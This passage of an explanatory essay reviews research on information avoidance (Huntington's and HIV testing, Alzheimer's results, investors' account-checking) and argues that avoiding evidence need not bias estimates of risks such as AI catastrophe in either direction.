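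In the 2011 version of their paper, Oster and colleagues reported that carriers were more likely to marry and no more likely to divorce, but in the 2013 version they reported the opposite. In the 2011 version, people with the strongest signs showed some change in pregnancy and recreation but none in retirement. The results for particular events are therefore fragile, but in both versions most untested people behaved like those without the gene.

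Someone with accurate beliefs could also behave this way if retiring too early were much worse than retiring too late. For a person with a 90% risk, wrongly acting as if they were sick would have to be at least nine times as bad as wrongly acting as if they were healthy. Oster and colleagues asked 300 people from the general population which mistake they would prefer, and the answers split fairly evenly, both for retirement and for having children. The survey did not ask how much worse the other mistake would be, and its participants were not facing Huntington's disease. People may also need a confirmed diagnosis to claim disability benefits, which would delay retirement for someone who already suspects they have the disease.

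PHAROS participants may also be unlike other people at risk. No one who joined had taken the test, so the study provides little evidence about people who take it young. Oster and colleagues point out that such people are rare, and they found nearly the same results among participants who joined before age 45. People who volunteer for years of neurological examinations probably also think about the disease more than others do. That makes their low estimates more surprising, but it is also harder to tell from them what less interested relatives believe.

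### Other diseases

For other diseases, such as HIV and hereditary cancer, Oster and colleagues found almost no studies that asked people at risk to estimate their own chances, and the actual risk would be harder to calculate. Studies of people with a family history suggest that about 60% take a genetic test for breast and ovarian cancer risk and about 40% take one for colon cancer. A mutation in one of the BRCA genes greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but carriers can have more frequent screening or surgery to remove the ovaries. People at risk of Huntington's have no such options, which may be one reason far fewer of them take the test.

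As with Huntington's, people with a higher risk of carrying a BRCA mutation take the test more often. Meijers-Heijboer and co-workers found that people with a 50% chance were more likely to take it than people with a 25% chance. Foster and co-workers found that people had more cancer screening after a positive result, but a negative result did not change how much they had. Oster and colleagues infer that before the test, people at intermediate risk acted as if they were free of the mutation. But doctors may offer extra screening only to patients who test positive, so this is weaker evidence of a false belief than the Huntington's data.

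Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, pooled 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. They estimated that 30% of people avoided medical information or were likely to.

| Disease | Share avoiding information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
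| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's | 41% | 2–81% |

The rates are highest for the two diseases that doctors can do least about, which agrees with what Kőszegi's model implies about curable diseases. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the Alzheimer's estimate comes from only three studies, so the order is uncertain.

The 40% figure for Huntington's looks inconsistent with studies in which 80% or more of people at risk don't take the test. Offer and colleagues combined five kinds of avoidance: avoiding information in general, saying one is likely to avoid it, staying away from doctors, refusing a test, and not returning for a test result. Someone who tells a researcher they would like to take a test but never does can therefore count as willing in one study and untested in another.

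The pooled figure also includes people who would not count as avoiding information under Golman and colleagues' stricter definition. Offer and colleagues count any behaviour meant to prevent or delay getting available but possibly unwanted information. Some people who fail to collect a result may have forgotten or been unable to take time off work. People without health insurance avoided information slightly more often, possibly because of the price.

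Offer and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predict avoidance, using correlations that run from −1 to 1. The strongest predictor was the stigma people expected from a diagnosis (0.36), though this figure came from only three studies. People avoided information less when they felt able to manage their health (−0.28) and when they trusted the medical system (−0.25), and more when they felt overloaded with information (0.26). Anxiety was more weakly correlated with avoidance (0.14), and gender, race and ethnicity were not correlated with it.

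Some of these correlations may reflect sensible decisions. A person who distrusts doctors has less reason to expect a useful answer from them, and a person with too much to read may ignore a leaflet for lack of time. Perceived threat had an average correlation of zero with avoidance, which counts against the idea that fear alone drives it. But the correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.42 to 0.28. A serious threat gives people more reason to look and more reason to be afraid, and which reason is stronger may depend on the setting.

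The underlying studies also have weaknesses. About half came from the United States, 82% did not sample people at random, and only 3% were preregistered. Most measured people's characteristics and their avoidance without changing either, so they cannot show that stigma or distrust causes people to avoid information.

### Wanting to know in principle

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that information about one gene be left out. Offer and colleagues recall that it was APOE, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. However, Psychiatric Times' *Do Patients Want to Know Whether Alzheimer Disease Awaits Them?* (2017) reports that three-quarters of older Americans in a national survey would accept a free test that could definitely predict the disease.

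Fewer people accept their results when the offer is real than when it is hypothetical. In *Research Participant Interest in Learning Results of Biomarker Tests for Alzheimer Disease*, Goswami, Hartz and colleagues (2025) offered 274 volunteers in a long-running study of ageing the results of tests for biological signs of Alzheimer's. The researchers already had the results, so the volunteers only had to say yes, but 40% declined. In interviews, the most common reason for declining was that knowing would be a burden. Washington University School of Medicine, where the researchers work, reports that far more participants had said they would like to learn their risk than went on to do so.

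This is unusually clear evidence of information avoidance, because the volunteers didn't need to arrange another test and faced few practical obstacles. People with a parent who had Alzheimer's dementia were more likely to decline their results, even though the information was probably more relevant to them. They may have had a clearer idea of what a bad result would mean. Participants who identified as Black were also more likely to decline, whereas Offer and colleagues found no general link between race and avoidance.

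Researchers also overestimated how many people would want the test for Huntington's disease. Anderson recalls that when scientists found the gene in 1993, they expected many people at risk to take it, if only to end the uncertainty. Reviews of genetic testing for breast cancer find that more people say they would take a hypothetical test than take a real one. People answering a survey do not have to live with the result, so surveys about hypothetical tests will tend to understate how many would refuse a real one.

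People are much keener to see results from tests they have already chosen to take. *Disclosure of Alzheimer’s disease blood-based biomarker results in a primary care setting*, a review of how doctors should report these tests, says that over 95% of patients want their results right away. But this figure excludes people who avoided the news by never taking a test, so it doesn't show that few people avoid medical information.

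### How people feel after finding out

Whether people are right to dread test results depends partly on how they feel after getting them. Hartz, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *No cognitive or psychological impact from returning research Alzheimer disease biomarkers*, ran a randomised trial with 341 people aged 65 or over who had no cognitive impairment. They offered participants their APOE type, the results of blood tests or brain scans, and an estimate of their risk of developing symptoms within five years. The trial had a delayed start, so the researchers could compare people who had received their results with people who were still waiting. They concluded that receiving the results had no effect on symptoms of depression or on cognition.

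The trial tested whether any harm was larger than a limit chosen in advance, so it cannot rule out small effects. An average can also hide a few people who took the news badly. And the participants had agreed to receive their results before the researchers assigned them to a group, so the trial provides no direct evidence about people who refuse. If people who expect to cope badly tend to decline, those who accept will look resilient even if the others' fears are justified.

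Another study followed 199 healthy adults who had brain scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. They answered questions about their mood before the scan and six months after learning the result. Neuroscience News' *Knowing Alzheimer’s Risk Lowers Anxiety, But Motivation Fades* reports that their anxiety fell. People are likely to be anxious just before a scan, so some of this fall might have happened whatever they learned. Their motivation to keep up healthier habits also fell, so the practical benefit of the information may fade too.

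These findings concern Alzheimer's disease, where a bad test result means a higher risk, and many people who receive one will not develop symptoms within five years. A positive Huntington's test means that a person will almost certainly develop the disease, and it often comes in the middle of their working life. So the Alzheimer's trials do not show that people who refuse the Huntington's test exaggerate how bad the news would feel.

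There is little evidence about how people fare when they refuse testing. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* notes that researchers have largely ignored people who know they are at risk and choose not to be tested, partly because such people may have little contact with health services. Offer and colleagues planned to pool studies of how avoidance affects well-being, life satisfaction and mortality, but could not find enough data.

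## Do investors look away when markets fall?

Investors can decide every day whether to check their accounts, while most people decide about a medical test only a few times in their lives. Investment firms record each login, so researchers can see whether people look less often when they have reason to expect bad news. Three large datasets suggest that they do, although one group of active British investors checked more often after falls as well as after rises.

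### How the ostrich effect came to mean not checking

Galai and Sade first described the ostrich effect in asset returns, not in how often people check their accounts. They compared assets that were equally risky but not equally easy to sell. Investors usually demand a higher return on an asset that is hard to sell, but Galai and Sade found such assets paid less, and the gap was wider in uncertain times. As Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Meerkat Effect*, Galai and Sade thought investors would give up some return for "the bliss of ignorance". It is harder to find out what a hard-to-sell asset is worth, so its owner sees fewer losses.

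On this account, investors prefer to get news late whether it is good or bad, whereas Karlsson and colleagues expected the preference to depend on whether the market had just risen or fallen. They also point out that real ostriches do not bury their heads. A hen threatened on her nest lays her neck flat on the ground.

Karlsson and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of records. Swedes can choose how to invest part of their state pension, and between 2002 and 2004 about 10,900 people logged in to their pension accounts on an average day. When the Stockholm index was 1% above its average for the previous four days, 120 to 140 more people than usual checked without trading, an increase of just over 1%. The other records came from Vanguard, a large American investment company, whose clients logged in about 417,000 times a day between 2006 and mid-2008. A rise of the same size brought 18,000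 to 23,000 more logins, or about 5%. Both sets contained only daily totals, so the researchers could not follow individuals.

### Logins in 2007 and 2008

Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) followed individual investors in *Financial Attention*, using Vanguard's records of 1.2 million retirement accounts. They focused on a random sample of 100,000 people who received no quarterly statements by post and so relied more on the website. Over two years, the median investor logged in on 36 days and traded on one.

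On days after the Dow Jones index had fallen, 9.5% fewer investors logged in than on other days. A fall over the rest of the previous week lowered logins by about another 4%, and so did a fall over the rest of the previous month. A 10-point rise in the VIX, an index of how much traders expect share prices to swing, also went with about 4% fewer logins. This is hard to explain if people log in mainly to trade, since an unsettled market gives them more reason to consider changing their investments.

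The pattern reversed when losses were extreme. After the market fell more than about 3% in a day, more people logged in than after a day without change. Such days were rare, and most came during the crash in late 2008. Even investors who usually looked away logged in on those days, perhaps out of curiosity or to decide whether to move their money.

Not all investors looked away when markets fell. Of those who logged in at all, 55% tended to do so less after falls, and 45% tended to do so more. The pattern was statistically clear for only 13,862 accounts, because many people logged in too rarely. Of these accounts, 10,962 (79%) were checked less after falls and 2,900 (21%) were checked more. With almost 100,000 accounts, chance alone would produce about 2,400 apparently clear cases in each direction. The 10,962 cases are therefore far too many to be a coincidence, but many of the 2,900 may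 be due to chance.

Sicherman and colleagues think that the ostrich effect is a stable personal trait. The strength of a person's effect in 2007 correlated with its strength in 2008 at 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.17 when they compared people's rankings, so the trait is far from fixed, although sparse logins also make it hard to measure. The effect was stronger among men, older people and those with larger accounts. Older people and those with larger accounts may have felt that they had more at stake.

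### Trading, news and habit

Investors who logged in were more likely to trade after a fall than after a rise, which is some evidence against the idea that people log in less after a fall because they see no reason to trade. Once Sicherman and colleagues controlled for news coverage and expected volatility, about 8% fewer people logged in after a fall and those who did were about 8% more likely to trade, so the number of people trading hardly changed.

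Weekend logins also suggest that trading is not the main reason investors check more when markets rise. Markets are closed, so someone who checks on Saturday and again on Sunday sees the same prices twice. Over 92 weekends, more people checked on both days after the market had risen during the week. Logins could also be raising prices, if people log in to buy shares. But in the Swedish data, the number of people who looked without trading moved with the index (a correlation of 0.35 after allowing for trades), while the number of trades hardly did (0.04 after allowing for looks).

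Investors might also log in more when the stock market rises because newspapers and television cover it more then. Sicherman and colleagues counted front-page articles about the market in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, and found that each extra article was associated with about 4% more logins. The ostrich effect remained after they controlled for this. Counting articles in two newspapers is a crude measure of news coverage, so investors who owned no shares provide a better check, because they saw the same news. Among 39,000 such investors who logged in at least once, 57% tended to log in more after the stock market fell. This may be because bonds were gaining value, or because these investors enjoyed seeing the losses they had avoided.

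Habit is an unlikely explanation too. Someone who checks every Monday morning will do so whatever the market did on Friday, so habit should hide an ostrich effect rather than create one. Only 4% of the sample logged in on more than half of all trading days.

The remaining difficulty is that investors may check their accounts more often in rising markets than in falling ones because they avoid looking at losses or because they enjoy looking at gains. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how often people look when markets have barely moved.

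### The meerkat effect

Gherzi and colleagues studied 617 British clients of Barclays Wealth Management from 2004 to 2009. Clients logged in more on days when the market rose or fell than on days when it stood still. The researchers had expected to find an ostrich effect that was stronger in anxious people. They called the pattern they found the meerkat effect, after the animals that stick their heads up to look around whenever something happens.

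The table shows what their estimates imply for a typical client, compared with a day on which the market did not move.

| Logins counted | Market up 1% | Market down 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All trading days | +5.9% | +2.2% |
| Trading days on which the client did not trade | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Weekends, after Friday's change | +1.9% | +3.1% |

On trading days, clients still looked less after a fall than after a rise of the same size. Duane Seppi, who worked on both ostrich studies, suggested to Gherzi and colleagues that any large movement might attract attention, while bad news might also put people off. When Gherzi and colleagues used the five-day average return and left out days with a trade, they found a mild ostrich effect, with fewer logins in falling markets. Seppi's explanation does not fit the weekend result, since more clients logged in after a bad Friday than after a good one. Clients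 could leave orders for Monday morning, so some may have been preparing to trade.

The two samples were very different. The Barclays clients logged in on 37% of trading days, while the Vanguard investors logged in on about 12% of all days. Barclays had invited only clients who traded more than once a year, and 617 of the 19,251 invited completed the survey, 93% of them men. These clients were not investing directly for their pensions, and a fall might have required a quick decision from them, whereas someone saving for retirement can often ignore a bad week. Gherzi and colleagues also suggest that active investors may want to get bad news over with.

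Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers analysed the data. Gherzi and colleagues matched weekday logins with the market's movement on the same day, while Sicherman and colleagues used the day before. In one analysis, Sicherman and colleagues also used a model that allowed for a sudden drop in logins when the market went from rising to falling, and they found a drop of about 6%. Beyond that point, logins rose by nearly 2% for each further 1% the market fell, close to the 2.2% among the Barclays clients. Gherzi and colleagues' model had no term for a sudden drop, so it could have missed one.

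More recent data from the same bank support the ostrich effect. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) studied about 97,000 accounts at Barclays Stockbroking between 2012 and 2016. These investors mostly picked their own shares, and in the days after buying one they were more likely to log in when the British market had risen. So active British investors are not always meerkats. However, the analysis left out periods in which people soon traded again, and the years it covered included no crash like that of 2008.

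Gherzi and colleagues used four survey questions to measure clients' neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious. As the market fell, more neurotic clients increased their logins more sharply than calmer ones, although the researchers had expected anxiety to keep them away. More neurotic clients did log in less at weekends, whatever the market did. This is evidence against a simple link between dread and avoidance, at least among people who trade often.

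Gherzi and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Brown and Kagel in which participants held one of twenty stocks and could look up how the other stocks had done. Most looked when their own stock was falling, but only a minority did when it was rising. Looking could help them switch to a better stock, so the experiment mainly suggests that people look at unpleasant information when they have a use for it. The ostrich effect is best supported for ordinary savers after modest falls.

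### Looking at what one already knows

James B. Stewart wrote in The New York Times that, by his own long-standing rules, it was time to buy shares. But to do so he would have to log in to his account, which would first show him the value of his portfolio. "I haven't looked in days," he wrote. "I don't want to look now." He already had a fair idea of what he would see, so he was not only avoiding new information.

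Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues quote Stewart to introduce attention utility, the pleasure or pain of attending to something one already knows. A person can enjoy seeing a trophy on their shelf even though they already know they won it. Similarly, an investor may log in to enjoy a gain they already know about, or avoid looking at a loss they know they have made.

A fall in the market does not tell investors exactly what happened to their own shares, so earlier studies could not separate attention utility from fear of learning something. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues looked at the five trading days after someone bought a share, if they made no other trade. Investors logged in on about 45% of days after the share had lost value or stayed level, and 3.7 percentage points more often after it had gained. The difference fell to about 1.5 points after the researchers controlled for the market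 and the investor's other shares. If investors had logged in only to find out whether the share had gone up, they would have been equally likely to look in either case, so they must have had some idea already.

But someone can know that a share has risen without knowing by how much, so Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also studied weekends and public holidays. Among people who had already logged in while the market was closed, those whose new share had gained on the last trading day were about 1 percentage point more likely to log in again the next day (a 5% relative increase). This effect is small, but these investors could not have been looking for a new price.

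They then ran three online experiments to see whether investors would give up money to avoid thinking about a share that had done badly. They asked investors which of their shares was worth the most, emailed them its performance over the past six months, and offered to pay them to complete a survey about it.

| Experiment | Investors | Response when the share had lost value | Extra response when it had gained | Extra response when it had beaten the market |
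|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Britain) | 1,753 | 25.7% | 5.1 points | 5.9 points |
| 2 (Britain) | 3,274 | 30.1% | 4.6 points | 4.3 points |
| 3 (United States) | 3,945 | 25.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) | 7.4 points |

In the second experiment, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues offered some people £2 instead of £1, which raised the response by 2.9 points. A gain raised it by 4.6 points, so they conclude that looking at a winning share motivates people more than doubling the payment does. However, both figures are uncertain enough that the true effects could be equal. In the third experiment, they removed the exact percentages from some of the emails and promised to reveal them in the survey. This did not make people more likely to take part, so curiosity about the figures probably wasn't what attracted them.

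The researchers could not assign gains and losses at random, though over six months these are close to random. People with a winning share may have been in a better mood and more willing to answer any survey. The experiments did not include a survey on another subject, which would have tested this. In the American experiment, beating the market mattered much more than making money, which suggests that people enjoyed being reminded that they had chosen well.

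### What happens when people don't look

These studies record when investors log in, not what they think their accounts are worth, so they cannot show that investors who look away are too optimistic. An investor who stays away because the market fell already knows that it fell, and may have a good idea of how much they have lost.

Not looking may help investors, because people who don't log in are less likely to sell in a panic. Of the clear ostriches whose trading leaned one way or the other, 51% traded more after falls than after rises, compared with 88% of those who looked more after falls. But Vanguard's data don't distinguish buying from selling, and Sicherman and colleagues did not compare the two groups' returns. They note that share prices have tended to recover after a bad day or week, which favours staying away, but that longer declines have tended to continue, which makes ignoring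 them more costly.

Not logging in can also prevent useful trades, as it did for Stewart. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that investors were about 10% more likely to trade their other shares on a given day if a share they had recently bought had gained. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people had logged in. They conclude that people who avoid looking at one loss also neglect the rest of their portfolio. But people who have already decided to trade must also log in, so this comparison cannot establish whether the login or the decision to trade came first.

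Unlike investors who show the ostrich effect, some deliberately stop looking in good times as well as bad. Rick Ferri wrote in Forbes that he and his wife left their fund statements unopened for about three years because their emotions had led them to make bad decisions before.

The case for looking is stronger with bank accounts and debts than with long-term investments, because an overdrawn account costs more the longer its owner ignores it, while a long-term investor who ignores a brief fall in share prices may lose nothing. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite research by Olafsson and Pagel on users of a financial app in Iceland, who avoided checking their accounts when they were deep in debt, were short of cash or had spent a lot. Olafsson and Pagel, and a separate study by Carlin and colleagues, concluded that people could avoid substantial penalty charges by checking more often.

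## What makes people willing to look?

Someone who avoids bad news may still have an accurate idea of it. To find out whether avoidance has distorted people's beliefs, researchers can persuade some of those avoiding the information to look, then ask what they believe. The economist Rebecca Thornton did this with HIV results in Malawi. Psychologists have also used short exercises to make people more willing to look, but their experiments tracked whether people looked, not what they believed afterwards.

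### Paying people to collect HIV results

Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, reports an experiment with 2,812 people in about 120 villages. In 2004 nurses offered free HIV tests door to door, and 91% of those asked agreed. Each person then drew a token from a bag to determine how much they would be paid for collecting their results, from nothing to three dollars. The average was about one dollar, roughly a day's wage. Two to four months later, people could collect their results at temporary tents, on average two kilometres from their homes.

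Of the people who drew zero, 34% collected their results. A voucher of any value raised this by 43 percentage points. Thornton also fitted a curve to show how uptake changed with the amount. Adding its values to the 34% gives these estimates:

| Voucher | Share collecting their results |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| $0.10 | 58% |
| $0.50 | 68% |
| $1 | 77% |
| $2 | 85% |
| $3 | 81% |

The fall at the end probably comes from the shape of the curve. *Know Your Status* (2011), a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials on poverty, charts the actual uptake, which rises until the voucher reaches one dollar and then stays flat. Thornton reports that even the smallest vouchers doubled the share, slightly more than the curve implies.

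People who will walk two kilometres to hear an HIV result in return for ten cents can't have been very determined to avoid it. Many of those who stayed away were probably put off by the trip, since people who lived more than 1.5 kilometres from a tent were 6% less likely to go. Thornton notes that nearly everyone stays for the result when a clinic can give it on the spot, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi* reports that rapid testing at home raised uptake more than anything else. Thornton concludes that psychological barriers, if they exist, are easy to overcome with small rewards.

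This conclusion may be too strong, because a voucher can do more than compensate people for the walk. Neighbours might take a visit to the tent as a sign that a person fears infection, and the money gives that person another reason to be there. An interviewer overheard one woman who had drawn zero explain that she did not check her results because "there was nothing for me there". About a fifth of the people with vouchers still did not go, and anyone determined not to know would be in that group. People with HIV were about 5 percentage points less likely to collect their results than people without it, and 11 points less likely in the district where HIV was most common. Some may have suspected they had HIV and avoided finding out, but others may have been too ill to walk.

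Trials in Zimbabwe have also linked incentives to more HIV testing. In a Harare trial, paying caregivers a fixed sum or entering them in a cash lottery led more older children and adolescents to take the test, according to *Financial incentives to improve uptake of partner services for sexually transmitted infections*, the plan for a later trial.

### What people believed after looking

Thornton asked people how likely it was that they had HIV, once before the test and again about two months after the results were ready. The possible answers were "no likelihood," "some likelihood," "high likelihood" and "don't know." The table shows the share who gave any answer other than "no likelihood."

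| | Before the test | Later, result not collected | Later, result collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without HIV | 43% | 49% | 13% |
| People with HIV | 58% | 46% | 50% |

Only 6.3% of the sample had HIV, so looking brought good news for most people. Those who did not look went on worrying about an infection they did not have. Not looking went with too much fear, the opposite of what the ostrich effect might suggest. But the table groups together everyone who did not rule out infection, whether they saw some likelihood or a high one, so it does not show how much they overestimated their risk.

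The later survey included only 72 people with HIV, and beliefs about being infected were not clearly different between those who had collected their results and those who had not. Half of those who had collected a positive result said there was no chance they were infected. They may have been in denial, distrusted the test or wanted to hide the result from the interviewer. Condom purchases suggest that some were hiding it. Interviewers offered everyone cheap condoms, and sexually active people with HIV who had learned their result bought about 1.7 more on average than those who had not, though this comparison includes only 52 people.

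Comparing people who looked with people who did not can be misleading, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The lottery solves this problem. Researchers can compare everyone who drew a voucher with everyone who drew zero, whether or not they went, and then divide by how much the vouchers raised uptake:

effect of looking = (average belief with voucher − average belief without) / (share looking with voucher − share looking without)

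If looking lowered the share of people who worry by 38 percentage points, and the vouchers led an extra 43% of people to look, worry would be about 16 points lower across the whole voucher group. Dividing that drop by 0.43 gives back the 38. The method assumes that the voucher affects beliefs only by getting people to look. It also gives the effect only for people a voucher could persuade, which leaves out the most determined avoiders.

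Thornton (2012) used this method in *HIV Testing, Subjective Beliefs and Economic Behavior*. A few months after the results, looking had made people without HIV more likely to say that they had no chance of being infected, but only if "don't know" counted as some chance. So looking mainly made uncertain people confident and changed few firm beliefs. Two years later the difference had disappeared among the same people, which is reasonable because they might have caught HIV since the test. When Thornton added a district that the earlier survey had left out, people without HIV who had looked were less sure that they were free of it than those who had not looked. This result came mainly from women in that district, and she could not explain it.

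For people with HIV, the longer-term results are too uncertain to show which way beliefs changed. After two years, more of those who had drawn a voucher said that infection was very likely, but more also said it was impossible. Thornton mentions a separate group of adolescent girls who had tested positive. Several months later, 39% of them said they had no chance of being infected. So people who look at bad news do not always believe it, or at least do not always admit it.

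### Affirmation and contemplation

Self-affirmation is an exercise in which people choose a value that is important to them and write about why it matters. In theory, people can face a threat more easily after reminding themselves of what they like about their lives. Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd, psychologists at the University of Florida, tried the exercise in three experiments, described in *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation* (2012). Participants filled in an online risk calculator for TAA deficiency, a disease the researchers had invented, and then chose whether to see their risk.

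Participants who had done the affirmation exercise were less likely to refuse to learn their result. In the second experiment, people were more likely to refuse when the result might oblige them to do something unpleasant, but the exercise removed this effect. In the third, some participants were told that simple pills could treat the disease and others that nothing could. Medical Xpress (2011) reports that people who had not done the exercise refused almost twice as often when they had no control over the disease as when they did. Those who had done it rarely refused in either case.

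The unaffirmed participants avoided the result more when it would force them to act, and also more when no action could help, as if they wanted to escape both a duty and distress. Howell and Shepperd accept that it can be rational not to learn about an incurable disease, though Howell points out that the news would give people time to put their affairs in order.

In a second set of experiments, Howell and Shepperd asked people to think about their reasons for looking or not looking. *Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation* (2013) reports that people who first answered questions about their motives were more likely to want to know their risk of type 2 diabetes. One question was whether they would regret not having found out earlier, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Contemplation*. In the next experiment, people who had listed and rated their reasons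 were more likely to want to know their risk of cardiovascular disease. In the third, listing reasons had the same effect for TAA deficiency, but only when people thought the disease was treatable, according to Medical Xpress' *Contemplation increases willingness to follow up with the doctor* (2013).

The two exercises therefore seem to work differently. Thinking about reasons can help people notice that a result would be useful, but it won't help when it wouldn't be. Affirmation worked even for an untreatable disease, so it probably makes bad news less upsetting.

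Neither set of experiments shows whether avoidance distorted beliefs, because all six measured whether people chose to look. The disease in the TAA experiments was invented, so participants had no true risk to compare their beliefs with. Refusing the result of an online calculator is also much less serious than refusing a real diagnosis. All six experiments come from the same two psychologists, and independent replications would make the findings more convincing.

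### Something useful to do with the answer

Oster and colleagues used their optimal expectations model to simulate what would lead more people at risk of Huntington's disease to get tested. In that model, a free test is worth taking only if Ω, the loss from acting healthy when sick, is larger than δ, the weight on pleasant anticipation. They first found the values that best matched how people in the Huntington's study behaved, then changed them one at a time.

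| Change | Simulated share taking the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Test costs nothing | 9.1% |
| Test costs twice as much | 1.1% |
| Acting wrongly matters more (minimum loss 0.90 instead of 0.86) | 30.8% |
| Anticipation matters less (weight 0.90 instead of 0.97) | 54.7% |

The working paper's introduction gives different figures, with a free test raising testing from 5% to 10%, but in both versions at least 90% of people remain untested. In a standard model without anticipation, everyone would take a free test. Oster and colleagues conclude that emphasising what people could do with a result would work better than making the test cheaper.

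The size of the other effects is much less reliable. Cutting the weight on anticipation by about 7% makes testing 23 times as common, because most people are almost indifferent about the test at the fitted values. Small errors in those values would therefore change the results greatly. The printed values also cannot be exactly the ones used to produce the table, because with δ at 0.968 and the largest Ω at 0.958, nobody would take even a free test.

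The simulation is compatible with the Malawi experiment, even though tiny sums of money made a big difference there. Making a test free removes a cost, while a voucher pays people to take it. Someone who slightly prefers no test to a free one will still get tested for a small payment, and most people in this model are close to indifferent. HIV results were also good news for about 94% of the people in Malawi, whereas a Huntington's test is about as likely to bring bad news as good.

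There is some evidence that people look more when a result is useful, including the contemplation experiments and the higher uptake of genetic tests for breast cancer. In Malawi, however, people who expected HIV treatment to become available in their area within five years were no more likely to collect their HIV test results than people who did not expect it. The prospect of treatment within five years may not give people much reason to look now.

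Oster and colleagues do not think everyone should take the test. In their model, people who refuse it prefer to be happier while they wait, so refusing is not a mistake, and forcing them to find out would make them worse off. They see a stronger case for encouraging tests when one person's ignorance harms others, as with a contagious disease such as HIV.

### Who wants to know

Some people are more willing than others to hear bad news, whatever exercise or payment researchers offer. American Medical News (2013) describes a short questionnaire by Howell, in which people mark on a seven-point scale whether they would want full information about their health, even if it was upsetting. Their answers predicted whether they were willing to be screened for mouth or breast cancer.

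Emily Ho, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein built a broader scale in *Measuring Information Preferences* (2021), covering health, personal finance and what people would want to know about themselves. In three studies with more than 2,300 people, scores predicted real decisions to get or decline information, and people's preferences were fairly stable over time. But the same person could want information in one area and avoid it in another. Someone who avoids medical results will not necessarily avoid arguments about AI, so researchers would need to ask about AI separately. The scale measures how much people want to know, not how accurately they judge a risk, so a low score is not evidence that someone underestimates it.

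### From test results to arguments

The best part of Thornton's experiment to copy is the lottery. Researchers could offer randomly chosen people money to read arguments about a disputed risk, then compare the later estimates of everyone who got the offer with those of everyone who did not. This would avoid the problem that people who choose to read about a danger may already be more worried about it. But the payment might itself change beliefs, for example by suggesting that the researchers think the danger is serious. Paying a comparison group to read something else could reduce this problem.

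An argument is also different from a test result. An HIV test gives a clear answer that most people have little reason to doubt, yet half of those with a positive result did not accept it when an interviewer asked. If someone reads an argument that AI might cause a catastrophe and their estimate doesn't change, they may have resisted bad news, or they may have understood the argument and reasonably rejected it. Reading an argument also takes longer than hearing a result, so more of the people who decline to read it will be busy.

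The experiments on treatable and untreatable diseases may be a better guide. One person can do little to prevent an AI catastrophe, so for most people news about AI risk is like being diagnosed with an untreatable disease. If so, asking them to think about their reasons for looking might not help, but an exercise that makes the news less upsetting might. This is a guess based on experiments with a made-up disease. Studies of how people respond to messages about AI risk are more direct evidence.

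*Learning from Others’ HIV Testing* (Godlonton and Thornton, 2013) provides the closest medical example of a shared risk. It uses the same lottery in Malawi to study how people reacted when others in their community learned their HIV results. As more people learned their results, others in the community lowered their estimates of how many deaths were due to HIV/AIDS. Condom use also fell, although people without HIV did not have significantly more partners. Here, too, more information made people less worried, and it may have made them less careful. But each test result added a fact about how common the disease was, and nobody can run such tests for a catastrophe that has never happened.

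## Does not looking make a risk estimate too low?

People who avoid information can overestimate a risk or underestimate it. In Malawi, about half of the people without HIV who did not collect their results thought they might be infected. In the Huntington's study, untested people with near-certain signs of the disease put their risk at only about 50%. Researchers could spot these errors because they had HIV test results and neurological examinations. When nobody can measure a risk, we can't conclude that people underestimate it just because they have avoided alarming evidence.

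### Missing evidence could have pointed either way

Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that the world is dangerous in some way. They can read a free report, which will be either alarming or reassuring. The report is alarming 80% of the time in a dangerous world and 20% of the time in a safe one.

Imagine 1,000 worlds that all look the same to this person, 200 dangerous and 800 safe. The report is alarming in 160 of the dangerous worlds and 160 of the safe ones, so an alarming report should raise the person's estimate to 160 in 320, or 50%. It is reassuring in 40 dangerous worlds and 640 safe ones, so a reassuring report should lower the estimate to 40 in 680, or 5.9%. Before reading, the person has a 32% chance of ending up at 50% and a 68% chance of ending up at 5.9%, which average out to the original 20%.

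The same is true of any evidence, because

P(danger) = P(alarming) × P(danger | alarming) + P(reassuring) × P(danger | reassuring)

where the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the prior, and the right side is the average posterior. Both sides count the same dangerous worlds, but the right side first sorts them by what the report turned out to be. So, as with the imperfect medical test, someone who updates correctly cannot expect evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. If they did expect it to, they should already have moved.

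Someone who practises blanket avoidance, looking at none of the evidence, reassuring or alarming, stays at 20% whether the world is dangerous or safe. People who read the report end up at 41% on average in a dangerous world and 15% in a safe one, so the avoider's estimate is lower than theirs if the danger is real and higher if it isn't. A critic who claims that the missing evidence would have raised the avoider's estimate is assuming that the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. A sceptic makes the same mistake by claiming that worried people would calm down if they read the reassuring arguments.

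Avoidance does make estimates less accurate. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared gap between an estimate and the truth, which counts as 1 in a dangerous world and 0 in a safe one. Lower scores are better, and readers average 0.12 while avoiders average 0.16.

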